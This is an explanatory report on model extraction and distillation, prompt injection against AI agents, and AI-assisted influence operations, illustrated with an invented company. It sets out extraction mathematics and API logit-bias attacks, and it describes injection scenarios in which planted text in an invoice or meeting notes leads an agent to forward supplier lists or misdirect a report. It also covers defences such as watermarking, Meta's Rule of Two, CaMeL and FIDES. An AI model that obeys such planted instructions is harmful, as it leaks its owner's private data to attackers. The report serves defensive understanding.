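# Model theft, prompt injection and AI-driven influence operations as threats to organizations

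## Three threats and what each one attacks

Three ways of attacking an organization have grown with artificial intelligence (AI): model extraction, prompt injection and influence operations. In model extraction, an outsider copies a company's AI model by sending it questions and learning from the answers. In prompt injection, an attacker plants text where an AI system will read it, and the system follows that text instead of its owner's instructions. An influence operation is a coordinated campaign to shift what people think or do while hiding who is behind it. Such campaigns are old, but generative AI, which produces text, images and sound on request, has made them cheaper to write. The three threats have little in common technically, but they belong together because one organization can suffer all of them and a defence against one does almost nothing against the others.

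### From tokens to agents

A language model is a program that continues text. It splits the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a list of numbers. The numbers pass through many layers of arithmetic, and the last layer produces a probability for every token in the model's vocabulary. The software picks one of the likelier tokens, adds it to the text and repeats the calculation to choose the next one.

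A model's arithmetic uses weights, the learned numbers that set how strongly each part of the network acts on the next. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a review that more than a hundred experts helped to prepare, explains that when the model makes a mistake on a training example, an algorithm adjusts the weights to improve its performance. Training repeats this over billions or trillions of examples. Developing a leading system from scratch now costs hundreds of millions of dollars. The resulting weights are stored in a file, and anyone who has that file and enough chips can run the model without the developer's permission.

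Some developers publish their models' weights. Others keep the weights on their own servers and sell access through an API (application programming interface), which lets a customer's software send text to the model and receive text back without getting access to the weights. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a catalogue of attacks from the US standards agency NIST, calls this "query access".

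Many recent models write out intermediate steps, called a reasoning trace or chain of thought, before they answer. In an example from Bengio and colleagues, a model working on a riddle considers a pencil, coffee beans and a candle, and explains why the beans fit best. Providers often hide the trace from customers.

One reason to hide it is distillation, a method that trains one model, the student, on the outputs of another, the teacher. The student's developers collect the teacher's answers to many questions and adjust the student's weights until it answers in much the same way. The Frontier Model Forum's *Adversarial Distillation* (2026) describes this as a cheap way to move skills from a large model to a small one with little loss of performance. Bengio and colleagues cite researchers who fine-tuned highly capable models on as few as 1,000 examples from a stronger one. Because distillation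 requires an existing teacher, it cannot by itself push past the best existing models.

Much distillation is ordinary engineering. The Chinese lab DeepSeek, for instance, trained some of its other models on reasoning that its R1 model produced. Distillation becomes adversarial when the original model's owner forbids the copying and someone does it anyway, usually through disguised accounts.

An AI agent is a language model that can act through tools such as a browser, a mailbox or a terminal for running code. Software called scaffolding connects the model to these tools. When the model outputs a tool request, the scaffolding carries it out and adds the result to the model's input, and the model continues from there. An agent settling an invoice might search the mailbox, open a message, look up the order and send a reply, with nobody approving the steps in between. Prompt injection exploits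 the fact that whatever the agent opens enters the same stream of tokens as its instructions.

### One company, three exposures

Fernhill, an invented company, sells a language model that checks commercial leases. The model's quality comes from years of corrections by Fernhill's own lawyers. The accounts department runs an email agent with access to the supplier database. Fernhill's customers are property managers, who read social media.

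A rival that wants to copy Fernhill's lease model opens forty API accounts under different names, sends in 100,000 leases and trains a student model on the replies. The rival pays for every query and doesn't break into any system. Fernhill still has its weights, and its servers run as before. But if the student model performs well, Fernhill is no longer the only seller.

*Stealing Machine Learning Models via Prediction APIs* (Tramèr, Zhang and colleagues, 2016) popularized the term "model extraction" for attacks of this kind. The paper lists other motives besides free use of the model. A copy can leak information about private training data, and if the model is a spam or fraud filter, a criminal can use what the copy reveals to evade the original.

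The term "model extraction" is now used inconsistently. Vassilev and colleagues reserve it for attacks that recover details of a model's architecture or parameters, and a distilled student may share neither with its teacher. *U.S. Vows to Fight Distillation Attacks* (Uren, 2026) uses "distillation attack" and "model extraction attack" interchangeably. This wider sense is closer to the original, since Tramèr and colleagues defined the attacker's aim as duplicating what the model does. It also suits an organization better, because a rival with an equally good lease checker does Fernhill the same damage whether or not the two models have similar weights.

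Theft of the weights file is a different crime. It requires a hacker or a disloyal employee, and it gives the thief the exact model without any training.

Anyone who knows the email agent's address can reach it. An attacker sends what looks like a supplier's invoice, containing a passage, perhaps in white text on a white page, that tells the agent to forward the supplier list to an outside address. The attacker needs no password because the agent already has permission to open the database and send mail. Greshake, Endres and colleagues (2023), in *Not what you've signed up for*, named this "indirect prompt injection" because the attacker never deals with the model and only leaves text where the model will retrieve it. They found that text on a web page, hidden from the user, could steer Microsoft's Bing Chat. They also warned that an assistant able to read and send email might spread the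 planted text to other people's assistants like a computer worm.

The shorter name, "prompt injection", is a few months older. Willison (2022) proposed it in *Prompt injection attacks against GPT-3*, after Riley Goodside posted examples in which OpenAI's GPT-3 model abandoned a translation because the sentence it was given to translate contained a different instruction. Willison took the word "injection" from SQL injection, an old flaw in which a website runs text typed by a visitor as a database command.

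The remaining threat to Fernhill is an influence operation, which doesn't involve the company's own machines. Two hundred social media accounts posing as property managers begin to complain that the lease checker leaks clients' contracts. *Generative Language Models and Automated Influence Operations* (Goldstein, Sastry and colleagues, 2023) defines an influence operation as any covert or deceptive attempt to sway what a chosen audience thinks. The campaign against Fernhill qualifies even if the leak is real, because the property managers are fake. The same accurate complaint from a competitor under its own logo would be marketing. A campaign also doesn't have to persuade anyone, since the definition includes operations that stir up people who already agree and operations that only crowd out other news.

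Both the term "influence operations" and the practice predate generative AI. RAND's *Foundations of Effective Influence Operations* (2009) offered the US Army a framework for them, and in the 1980s the Soviet Union spread the claim that the US government had created HIV in a laboratory. Goldstein and colleagues expected language models to bring in propagandists who could not afford a staff of writers, and to make campaigns harder to detect. Investigators had often caught earlier campaigns by their copied-and-pasted text, but a model can word every message differently.

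The audience can be anyone the organization depends on. Customers may cancel and investors may sell. Staff may leave, neighbours may fight a building permit, and a regulator may open an inquiry because it has received so many complaints.

So Fernhill has three roles: it owns a model, operates an agent, and has a reputation among people it needs. Many organizations have only the last two. A hospital that has never trained a model may well run an agent, and it certainly has a reputation with the public. The role also determines how much an organization can do to protect itself. Fernhill can watch its own API for odd customers and restrict what its agent may send. It has no such control over the two hundred accounts, since the social media platform holds the evidence, perhaps along with the AI company whose model wrote the posts. Goldstein and colleagues point out that even the platform will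 struggle to tell whether a campaign uses a language model unless AI developers help. Vassilev and colleagues have no entry for influence operations in their catalogue, which makes sense, since they classify attacks on AI systems rather than attacks that use AI as a tool.

The three threats overlap somewhat. Willison showed that injected text can make an application print its hidden instructions, which a start-up may regard as a trade secret, so an injection can amount to a small theft. Greshake and colleagues warned that a hijacked search assistant could give its users slanted summaries or hide sources, which would make prompt injection a tool for an influence operation.

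### Possible, attempted, harmful

Discussions of these threats often fail to distinguish whether an attack is possible, whether somebody has tried it, and whether it has caused a loss. Tramèr and colleagues extracted models from the online services of Amazon and BigML, in one case with 650 queries in 70 seconds. The researchers had trained those models in their own accounts, so the work is strong evidence that the attack was possible but no evidence that attackers were using it.

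In September 2026, three US agencies, the NSA, the FBI and CISA, said that DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI had extracted billions of tokens from American models since 2024, according to Defense One's *China is trying to steal US AI models' secrets, intel agencies warn* (2026). Intelligence Community News' *NSA, FBI, and CISA warn of China-based AI distillation campaigns* notes that the agencies recognized distillation itself as a legitimate technique. If the accusation is right, the companies obtained a large amount of model output, but the token count does not measure what the models' owners lost. That depends on how much the tokens improved the companies' own models, and how many buyers then chose those models over the American ones.

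An attack can also succeed and do almost no harm. In September 2022, a recruitment start-up released a Twitter bot that used GPT-3 to answer posts about remote work. Strangers soon got it to recite its instructions and promise to overthrow the president. According to Willison, the harm was mainly embarrassment for the start-up.

In *Defining AI incidents and related terms*, the OECD similarly separates actual harms ("AI incidents") from potential dangers ("AI hazards"). Two categories are too few for security purposes. An attack that failed last week and an attack that exists only on paper are both potential dangers, but the failed one is evidence that someone is interested in attacking the organization.

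The kind of evidence determines which claims it can support. A mathematical proof is the strongest evidence that an attack is possible. If a proof shows that every model of a certain form can be reconstructed after a certain number of queries, no engineering can protect a model of that form while the proof's assumptions hold. But a real service may round its outputs or limit the number of queries, and then the proof may no longer apply.

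An experiment shows that a particular attack worked on a particular system at a measured rate, but that rate depends on what the researchers count. If they attack an agent ten times on each of ten tasks and succeed once on every task, the attack success rate is 10% counted by attempts and 100% counted by tasks. Experiments on defences have a further weakness, because a defence that stops a fixed list of known attacks may still fail against an adaptive attack, which is designed or tuned to beat that defence.

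Attempts show up mostly in the logs of companies that run AI models and social media platforms. A provider can see which accounts sent which queries and how they paid, but it has to infer who was behind the accounts and cannot count the attempts it missed. Meta and Twitter have removed well over a hundred influence operations since 2016, and Goldstein and colleagues say the true number is probably higher because the operators tried to stay hidden. A provider that accuses a competitor also has a commercial interest in the story, which is a reason to look for a second source but hardly a reason to dismiss the accusation.

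Case reports are the best place to look for harm because they follow one event from cause to consequence. In 2016 Russia's Internet Research Agency, a company that ran fake social media accounts, used Facebook to organize a protest and a counter-protest outside the Islamic Da'wah Center in Houston. Goldstein and colleagues regard the effect as relatively easy to trace, since neither crowd would have come without the agency. But one case is a poor guide to the average effect of such operations. Christopher Bail and colleagues, whose study Goldstein and colleagues cite, compared Twitter users who had and had not interacted with the agency's accounts, and found no substantial effect on their political attitudes. Clicks and shares, the figures researchers most often have, would not have shown whether attitudes changed, because they only record contact with a message.

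The hardest thing to learn is how common the harm is. Bengio and colleagues consider the use of AI for scams, fraud and blackmail to be well documented, but they find that systematic data on its prevalence and severity is limited. Surveys of organizations can provide numbers, but they miss copied models and hijacked agents that nobody noticed. Respondents may also interpret "attack" differently, with one counting a blocked email and another a lost contract, so the wording of the question matters as much as the percentage.

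## What can be copied by querying a model: the mathematics

School algebra is enough to copy some models exactly. A logistic regression multiplies each input by a weight, adds the products to a constant called the bias, and converts the total into a probability. With d inputs, it has d weights and one bias, so copying it means finding d + 1 unknown numbers. Tramèr and colleagues observed that each probability the model returns gives one linear equation in those unknowns, and that d + 1 random queries are very likely enough to solve for all of them.

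For example, a model might have two inputs, weights 2 and −1, and bias 0.5. An attacker who knows none of these numbers sends the queries (0, 0), (1, 0) and (0, 1), and the model returns 0.622, 0.924 and 0.378. The model computes each probability as p = 1/(1 + e^(−z)), where z is the weighted sum of the inputs plus the bias. The attacker solves for z, the log-odds, using z = ln(p/(1 − p)), and gets 0.5, 2.5 and −0.5. Both inputs are zero in the first query, so the bias is 0.5. The second query adds only the first weight, so that weight is 2.5 − 0.5 = 2. Likewise, the second weight is −0.5 − 0.5 = −1, which gives the attacker all the model's parameters.

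Rounding the answers makes the copy less accurate but does not prevent copying. If the service rounded to one decimal place (0.6, 0.9 and 0.4), the same three queries would give weights of about 1.79 and −0.81 and a bias of about 0.41. More queries would make these estimates more accurate.

If the service returns only "yes" or "no", the attacker has to look for the points where the answer flips. In this model it flips at 0.5 along the second input and at −0.25 along the first, and these two points fix the ratio of the weights and the bias at 2 : −1 : 0.5. Each query halves the interval that contains the flip, so about ten queries locate each point to within a thousandth. The attacker can no longer tell the original from a model with weights 4 and −2 and bias 1, but the two give the same answers. For larger models, Tramèr and colleagues found that attacks using labels alone needed up to 100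 times as many queries but still matched the target on more than 99% of possible inputs.

### Copying the skill, the mistakes or the weights

How hard a model is to copy depends on what the copy is for. *High Accuracy and High Fidelity Extraction of Neural Networks* (Jagielski, Carlini and colleagues, 2019) distinguishes accuracy, which means getting the right answers, from fidelity, which means giving the same answers as the original, including the wrong ones. Suppose Fernhill's lease checker overlooks a certain kind of break clause. A rival building a competing product wants accuracy and would prefer a copy without that flaw. A landlord trying to slip a bad clause past the checker needs fidelity, because a copy without the flaw can't be used to test which clauses the original will miss.

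A copy with perfect fidelity on every possible input is functionally equivalent to the original. Jagielski and colleagues reserve "exact extraction" for a copy with identical weights, and they show that queries cannot achieve it for common kinds of neural network. For example, ReLU neurons output zero for negative input and pass positive input through unchanged, so doubling a neuron's incoming weights and bias and halving its outgoing weights leaves every answer the same. Queries therefore cannot reveal which of countless equivalent sets of weights a model uses.

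Even functional equivalence can be infeasible to achieve. Jagielski and colleagues constructed two-layer networks that return zero everywhere except in one tiny region, which an attacker must find to copy the network. If each input can take p values, a network of width 3k can require on the order of p^k queries. With 256 values per input, as in an ordinary image, a network only 30 neurons wide can require about 10^24 queries. That is a worst case, and someone would have to build such a network on purpose. The outputs of trained ReLU networks reveal much more, because their graph consists of straight pieces joined at creases, and each crease marks where one neuron switches on. Jagielski and colleagues recovered a two-layer network directly from its outputs.

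Large language models are much harder to copy. They take text as input, so an attacker cannot change an input by a millionth to find where the slope of the output changes. They also contain components that the ReLU methods could not handle, return answers of limited precision, and are orders of magnitude larger than any model researchers had extracted.

### One layer of ChatGPT

In 2024, researchers recovered one layer, the last, from language models in commercial use. Before this layer, a language model condenses the prompt into a list of numbers called the hidden vector. The last layer is a matrix with one row for each token in the vocabulary. Multiplying it by the hidden vector gives each token a score, or logit, which is used to calculate the token's probability. Because the vocabulary may have 100,000 tokens while the hidden vector has only a few thousand numbers, the scores cannot all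 vary independently.

A toy model with a vocabulary of four words and a hidden vector of two numbers illustrates this. The attacker sees only the scores in the last three columns, not the hidden vectors or the matrix rows.

| Word | Row of the last layer | Scores, prompt A (hidden vector 2, 1) | Scores, prompt B (hidden vector 1, 3) | Scores, prompt C (hidden vector 3, −1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
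| rent | (1, 0) | 2 | 1 | 3 |
| lease | (0, 1) | 1 | 3 | −1 |
| tenant | (1, 1) | 3 | 4 | 2 |
| deposit | (1, −1) | 1 | −2 | 4 |

In every row, the score for C is twice the score for A minus the score for B. A fourth prompt would also produce some mixture of A and B. Since only two columns are independent, the hidden width must be two. Columns A and B together form a transformed version of the last layer. The pair for "tenant" (3, 4) is the sum of the pairs for "rent" (2, 1) and "lease" (1, 3), just as (1, 1) is the sum of (1, 0) and (0, 1) in the original layer. The attacker cannot undo the transformation, because a model with the transformed matrix and suitably altered hidden vectors would give identical scores. The attack therefore recovers the layer only up to a linear transformation.

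Carlini, Paleka and colleagues first tried this on open models in *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* (2024). On Pythia-1.4B, the number of independent columns rose with each query and stopped at 2,048, the model's true width. OpenAI's API returned log-probabilities for only the five most likely tokens, but it also let customers add a "logit bias" to tokens of their choice, and a large enough bias pushed any token into the top five. The researchers could therefore reconstruct every score by working through the vocabulary a few tokens at a time.

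With OpenAI's permission, they measured the hidden width of five models. This cost $1 for ada (1,024), $2 each for babbage (2,048) and babbage-002 (1,536), and $200 and $800 for two versions of GPT-3.5 Turbo. They also extracted the full last layer of ada for $4 and of babbage for $12. For security reasons, they did not extract the last layers of the other three models, but they estimated that the two GPT-3.5 layers would have cost $2,000 and $8,000. OpenAI confirmed the widths and asked them not to publish those of the GPT-3.5 models. Finlayson, Ren and Swayamdipta (2024) independently found the same weakness in *Logits of API-Protected LLMs Leak Proprietary Information*, and published an estimated width of about 4,096 for gpt-3.5-turbo, obtained for under $1,000.

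Both OpenAI and Google, whose PaLM-2 model had the same weakness, changed their APIs. At OpenAI, logit bias still influences which token the model picks but no longer alters the log-probabilities that the API returns. A customer described this change in the forum thread *Logit_bias does not work now*. Carlini and colleagues showed that an attacker can still find a token's score by adjusting its bias until the model picks that token, but this takes about 3.7 queries per score instead of 0.25.

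OpenAI still offers logit bias on some models, but its reasoning models do not support log-probabilities, according to an error message quoted in the forum thread *GPT 5.2 LogProbs support removed?*. Google, by contrast, added log-probabilities to the Gemini API on its Vertex AI platform in July 2025 (Dong, 2025, *Unlock Gemini's reasoning*).

The stolen layer was of little use on its own. In LLaMA 7B, an open model with a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens and a width of 4,096, the last layer holds about 2% of the weights. Carlini and colleagues saw no immediate practical consequence of knowing this layer and no obvious way to use it to recover the layers beneath.

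Cryptographers have since recovered deeper parts of models, but only in small ones. Zheng, Chen and Dong (2026), in *Cryptanalytic Extraction of a Single Full Transformer Block under Finite Precision*, recovered a complete transformer block, the unit that a language model stacks many of, with about a million parameters, using fewer than half as many queries as parameters. Their attack assumes privileges that no API customer has: the attacker knows the architecture, feeds in arbitrary numbers instead of words, and reads the block's entire output vector. Even then, some of the original matrices remain hidden because the block uses them only multiplied together. LLaMA 65B, no longer a large model, has roughly 60,000 times as many parameters as the block. Exact recovery of a leading model through its API still looks remote.

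### Why distillation needs none of this

Someone who wants to copy only a model's skill doesn't need its weights. Distillation adjusts the weights of another model, the student, to reduce the loss, a number that measures how far the student's predictions are from those of the original model, the teacher. If the teacher gives token k the probability q_k and the student gives it p_k, the usual loss is −Σ q_k ln p_k, summed over the vocabulary. Suppose the teacher gives "rent", "lease" and "deposit" probabilities of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, while the student gives them 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. The loss is then 0.887, and it would reach its minimum of 0.802 if the student's probabilities equaled the teacher's.

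An API that returns only text doesn't reveal the teacher's probabilities. The student's developers see only the word the teacher wrote, and the loss for that word is −ln p: 0.693 for "rent", 1.204 for "lease" and 1.609 for "deposit". Because the teacher writes "rent" 70% of the time, "lease" 20% and "deposit" 10%, the loss over many answers again averages 0.887. As long as the provider samples words from the teacher's unaltered probabilities, training on text has the same target as training on the full scores. The text is a noisier signal, but the developers can reduce the noise by collecting more answers.

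*A Survey on Model Extraction Attacks and Defenses for Large Language Models* (2025) defines the attack as a search through a family of possible models for the one with the lowest total loss on the collected answers. The formula does not include the teacher's weights. The attacker chooses the family, so the student need not resemble the teacher internally. However, nothing guarantees how the student will behave on questions unlike those in the collection. A rival who sends Fernhill 100,000 English leases may end up with a student that performs badly on Scottish ones.

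### What a provider gains by returning less

Hiding scores does conceal something, and Nie, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Identified-Set Geometry of Distributional Model Extraction under Top-K Censored API Access*, worked out exactly how much. Suppose an API shows the K highest scores out of a vocabulary of V tokens. Each hidden token could have any score up to the lowest visible one, τ. If Z is the sum of e^score over the visible tokens, the hidden tokens together could hold any share of the probability from zero up to

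U = (V − K)e^τ / (Z + (V − K)e^τ).

For prompt A in the toy model, an API that shows only "tenant" (3) and "rent" (2) leaves U at 0.35. The other two words could have anywhere from 0 to 35% of the probability between them, and the true figure is 16.5%. U is also the greatest possible distance between two sets of probabilities that both fit what the attacker saw, so an attacker with only that one answer can't narrow it, even with unlimited computing power.

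On a version of Qwen3-0.6B, a small open model with a vocabulary of about 152,000 tokens, the uncertainty U averaged 0.908 when 20 scores were visible. Twenty is also the usual maximum on commercial APIs, according to *Beyond Indistinguishability* (2026). But real APIs tend to return true probabilities instead of raw scores, so an attacker can subtract the sum of the visible probabilities from 1 to get the total probability of the hidden tokens. This reduces the average U to 0.176.

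Nie and colleagues then tested whether this uncertainty protects the skill. They trained the Qwen model on school mathematics until it solved 44.6% of test problems, up from 4.0%, and tried to transfer the gain to a student that started from the untrained version. Training on the top scores transferred 12% of the gain, and training on all the scores transferred 56%. Training on the teacher's written solutions transferred 96%, which corresponds to solving about 43% of problems. The written solutions transferred so much more because they contained the teacher's own working, while the scores covered only prompts that the researchers supplied. The test favored the attacker because the student and teacher had the same starting point, and the model was tiny. Still, a provider that hides its scores but sells its model's reasoning gives attackers the more useful training data.

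Golowich, Liu and Shetty (2025) found in *Sequences of Logits Reveal the Low Rank Structure of Language Models* that the redundancy of the last layer extends approximately to whole sequences of tokens. They generated a coherent continuation of one prompt by combining a model's scores on unrelated prompts, some of them nonsense, and noted that this might defeat filters that look for forbidden prompts. *Provably Learning from Modern Language Models via Low Logit Rank* (Golowich, Liu and Shetty, 2025) proves that an efficient algorithm can learn any model with enough of this structure if it can query the scores.

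Copying a model from text alone can be infeasible. Even a very simple model of this type can contain a "noisy parity", a puzzle whose answer depends on whether a secret selection of bits adds up to an odd or an even number, with occasional errors. Computer scientists widely believe that no efficient algorithm can learn it from examples. But this result concerns the hardest models in the class, so it gives the owner of an ordinary model little assurance, and student models do learn from ordinary text. The positive theorem requires the approximation error to fall quickly as the approximation grows more complex, whereas in the real model OLMo2-1b, halving the error takes roughly a thousandfold increase in complexity.

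Rounding outputs is an even weaker defense. In *Output Rounding Is Not a Free Defense Against Cryptanalytic Neural Network Extraction*, Noman, Vukelic and Jasuja stopped an early attack on ReLU networks by rounding outputs too finely for users to notice, because the attack depended on minute differences between answers. But the newer method of Zheng and colleagues works on blocks that compute in coarse 16-bit arithmetic, and the copy's outputs are off by at most 0.8%. Rounding also barely affects distillation, since a teacher's probability of 0.70 trains a student about as well as 0.7013.

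Query limits help most against exact recovery, where the number of queries grows with the number of parameters. An attacker using distillation can spread the queries over many accounts. Fernhill's imaginary rival, with forty accounts, would need to send only 2,500 leases from each, and a busy property manager might send as many. *DistillGuard* (2026) describes distillation queries as ones an API cannot distinguish from legitimate queries. A claim that a model "resists distillation" therefore means little without stated conditions. *What Does It Mean to Break a Distillation Defense?* (2026) proposes three conditions: how many queries the attacker may send, how much other data the attacker has, and what the interface allows.

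### Marks that pass to the student

A provider that cannot prevent copying may still be able to prove it. Every language model's last layer confines its scores to a particular high-dimensional ellipse, which acts as a signature. *Every Language Model Has a Forgery-Resistant Signature* (2025) shows that this signature can identify a model with high certainty from its log-probabilities. It can expose someone running an unmodified stolen file, but any change to the weights alters the ellipse, and a distilled student has a different ellipse because it has its own last layer.

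Evidence of distillation has to be present in the teacher's text, and a watermark can provide it. In a common design, a secret key and the preceding words divide the vocabulary into "green" and "red" tokens, and the provider's software makes the model slightly favour green ones. Readers don't notice this preference, but a student model learns it because it is trained to predict the teacher's words. Researchers call such a watermark radioactive. *TextSeal* (2026) reports that three watermarks passed from a 14-billion-parameter teacher to a 3-billion-parameter student through solutions to 5,000 mathematics problems.

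To test whether a suspect model has inherited a watermark, the provider feeds it watermarked text and counts how many of its next-token predictions are green. If half the vocabulary is green, a model that never saw the watermark should score about 5,000 out of 10,000. A score of 5,300 would happen by chance about once in a billion tests. *How Good is Post-Hoc Watermarking With Language Model Rephrasing?* (2025) warns that a model may repeat a green phrase simply because the phrase is already in its input, so the test must not count such repetitions.

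The watermark can be strong enough to detect in the student's ordinary writing. In an experiment in *WoE Wrote It?* (2026), the detector flagged about 80% of texts from students of two watermarked teachers, and under 1.5% of texts from students of unwatermarked teachers. In *Radioactive Feedback* (2026), a watermark passed to students that received none of the teacher's text, only its numerical grades for their own answers. That watermark was still detectable after further training, though deliberate removal weakened it.

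A student model can inherit only a pattern that repeats in the outputs it learns from. *A Watermark for Vision-Language-Action and World Action Models* (2026) compares two watermarks on models that control robots. The first was hidden in the random noise that the software draws for each action, and it left the overall behaviour unchanged. After distillation, the detector did no better than chance. The second pushed the robot's actions in a consistent direction, and the detector could still tell marked students from unmarked ones fairly well. A regular pattern is also easier for an outsider to find, so the provider has to give up some secrecy to get a watermark that students inherit.

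An outsider who finds the watermark's pattern can forge it. *DITTO* (2025) describes how to train a student model on a company's watermarked text, isolate the preference it inherits, and add that preference to an unrelated model, whose output then appears to carry that company's watermark. A watermark in a rival's output is therefore good evidence of distillation but not proof, so a provider making an accusation would also want account records.

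## Why prompt injection works, and defences that can be proved

An attacker can misuse Fernhill's email agent without a copy of its model, sometimes just by putting a sentence in an invoice. This works because the model receives the invoice in the same sequence of tokens as Fernhill's standing instructions and the employee's request. Willison (2025), in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, describes all of it as "glued together". Developers can put markers around the invoice and train the model to ignore commands between them. But the markers are tokens too, and the model has only a learned tendency to ignore those commands, because no part of it checks whether a command came from someone entitled to give one.

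### Why the cure for SQL injection does not carry over

Parameterised queries reliably prevent SQL injection. Suppose a visitor types a database command into a supplier search box on Fernhill's website. The site sends the database its own command with a placeholder for the search term, and sends the visitor's text separately. The database then treats the text as a name to look up, whatever it contains.

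In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* (December 2025), David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, argues that language models don't distinguish commands from data as databases do. A model only predicts the next token from all the text so far. Detecting attacks, training the model and marking outside text all try to add the missing distinction. Prompt injection may therefore never have a complete fix.

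David C prefers to compare the model to a "confused deputy", an older term for a program that can be tricked into using its privileges for someone who has fewer. For example, a recruiter's screening tool is a confused deputy if a hidden line in a CV can make it approve the candidate. Programmers can fix an ordinary confused deputy, but a language model is "inherently confusable". Its owner should assume that anyone who can get text to the model can use every tool the model has. If that is too risky, a language model may be the wrong choice.

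This argument is about guarantees, so it doesn't rule out a model that ignores nearly all planted commands. But attackers can keep rewording their commands, and Willison is suspicious of filters that vendors advertise as catching 95% of attacks, because in web security 95% "is very much a failing grade".

### Two rules about what an agent may combine

Even if nobody can guarantee how the model will behave, its owner can limit what the agent can do. Willison advises against giving one agent all three parts of what he calls the "lethal trifecta": access to private data, exposure to text an attacker could have written, and a way to send data out. Fernhill's email agent has all three, because it can open the supplier database, read mail from strangers and send mail. Removing any one of these abilities prevents the theft, but a way to send data out is easy to overlook. For example, an agent that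 can only load images from the web can still leak a password by including it in the web address it requests.

The trifecta is a test only for data theft. An agent that reads strangers' email and can delete files, but cannot send anything out, would pass the test, even though an instruction planted in an email could make it delete the files.

Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) covers this case. Under the rule, an agent may have no more than two of these properties in one session:

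- A: it processes untrustworthy input.
- B: it has access to sensitive systems or private data.
- C: it can change things or communicate with the outside.

An agent that needs all three must work under supervision, usually with a person approving its actions. Meta applies the rule to an imaginary email assistant. To remove A, the assistant reads mail only from trusted senders. To remove B, it runs in a test environment without real data. To remove C, it writes only to trusted recipients, or a person checks each draft.

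None of these versions is entirely safe. A trusted colleague can forward a stranger's email that contains planted text. Meta acknowledges that an assistant that cannot act on its own can still give its user a false summary. Willison, in *New prompt injection papers* (2025), objected that Meta's diagram labelled the combination of A and C "safe". For example, an agent that runs a company's public social media account can do damage without private data. Meta has since revised the diagram.

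Both rules also require someone to know everything the agent can do. That is hard when users combine tools from different sources in one assistant, and Willison points out that a single tool can provide all three parts of the trifecta.

### An address in the meeting notes

Some ordinary tasks need all three properties. Suppose a Fernhill employee asks the agent to send the quarterly report to the auditor, whose address is in Tuesday's meeting notes, which outside consultants can edit. The Rule of Two requires a person to approve the email, but it doesn't cover how to build an agent that needs less supervision.

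One of the consultants is dishonest and could attack in two ways. The first is to plant an order in the notes telling the agent to also send the supplier list to an outside address. The second is to replace the auditor's address with a similar one, without adding any instructions. An unprotected agent may well follow the planted order, and it has no indication that the address was swapped.

In *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections*, Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues (2025) assume that an attacker can fool the model. Their principle is that once an agent has taken in untrusted text, that text must be unable to trigger any action with harmful side effects. They describe six patterns, five of which apply to Fernhill's task.

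| Pattern | How it works | Does the planted order get the supplier list? | Does the swapped address get the report? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Action-selector | The model picks from a fixed menu of actions and never sees their results | No | No, but the employee has to type in the address |
| Plan-then-execute | The model commits to a list of tool calls before it reads any outside text | No | Yes |
| Map-reduce | A separate model without tools reads each document and may return only a restricted value, such as an email address | No | Yes |
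| Dual LLM | A model with tools plans the work, while a model without tools reads the notes and stores the address under a name such as $VAR | No | Yes |
| Code-then-execute | The model writes the whole task as a program, which can call a model without tools | No | Yes |

The remaining pattern, context-minimization, defends against attacks in the user's own request. If a customer tries to talk a sales chatbot into a discount, the software turns the request into a database search and deletes the customer's words before the model writes its reply.

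The swapped address gets through four of the patterns because it isn't an instruction. Those patterns control which tools the agent uses, but don't check where the inputs to those tools come from. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues acknowledge this limit in their example of an assistant that emails the day's schedule to the user's boss. Text planted in the calendar can't change the recipient, but it can rewrite the message.

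### CaMeL, step by step

CaMeL, which Debenedetti and colleagues at Google and ETH Zurich published in 2025, adds the missing check. It builds on Willison's dual LLM pattern and consists of a planning model, a quarantined model, an interpreter and a set of labels (Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues, *CaMeLoT*, 2026).

The planning model sees the employee's request and a description of the tools, but never the notes. It writes a program in a restricted form of the Python language. For Fernhill's task the program might look like this:

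```
notes   = read_document("Tuesday meeting notes")
address = ask_quarantined_model("Find the auditor's email address", notes)
report  = read_document("Quarterly report")
send_email(to=address, attachment=report)
```

The interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the program and makes the tool calls. On the second line, it gives the notes to the quarantined model, which has no tools and must return an email address. If the notes contain the planted order, it may affect the quarantined model's output, but the worst result is a wrong address. The planning model never receives that address, and the program doesn't change. No line of the program opens the supplier list, so the planted order fails. The agent can make only the tool calls in a plan that depends on trusted information alone, a property security researchers call control-flow integrity.

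To catch the swapped address, the interpreter labels every value with where it came from and who may read it. Here, the address came from a document that outsiders can edit, and only Fernhill's finance staff may read the report. Before each tool call, the interpreter runs a policy, a short function that checks the call and its labels and returns "allow" or "deny" with a reason. If Fernhill's policy forbids sending private documents to addresses from untrusted sources, the interpreter stops at the last line.

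It also stops there if the address is genuine, because a label records where a value came from, not whether it is correct. The employee then has to confirm the address or type it in. If Fernhill had written no policy, the report would have gone to the attacker.

Security is therefore "provable" only in a narrow sense. The guarantee holds if the labels are right, the policy forbids what it should, and the user, the planning model and the tools are trustworthy. Under those conditions, it holds however the planted order is worded, even if the quarantined model follows that order.

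### FIDES and the flow of information

A CaMeL program can only branch in ways the planning model wrote in advance. Microsoft's FIDES, described in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025), is more flexible because its planning model works one step at a time and sees the results of its tool calls, except for untrusted text. The software hides that text behind a variable name. If the planning model opens the variable, everything it does afterwards counts as untrusted, and the software blocks consequential actions such as bank transfers.

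FIDES labels each piece of data as trusted or untrusted and lists who may read it. When the agent combines documents, the result gets the stricter label. If Ann, Bo and Cy may read one document and Bo, Cy and Di may read another, only Bo and Cy may read a summary of both.

Costa and colleagues suggest that messages should require a trusted recipient but may contain untrusted text in the body. This rule blocks any address taken from Fernhill's meeting notes. A later Microsoft paper, *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues, 2026), also allows a message if every recipient already has permission to read its contents. If the auditor is on the report's list of readers, the agent can send the report without asking anyone. An attacker could then misdirect the report only to somebody else on the list.

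FIDES can also restrict the form of the quarantined model's answers. A yes or no is too short to contain an instruction, so a policy may allow it to influence an action. Fernhill could have the quarantined model choose from a list of five approved auditors. An injection could then at worst send the report to the wrong one.

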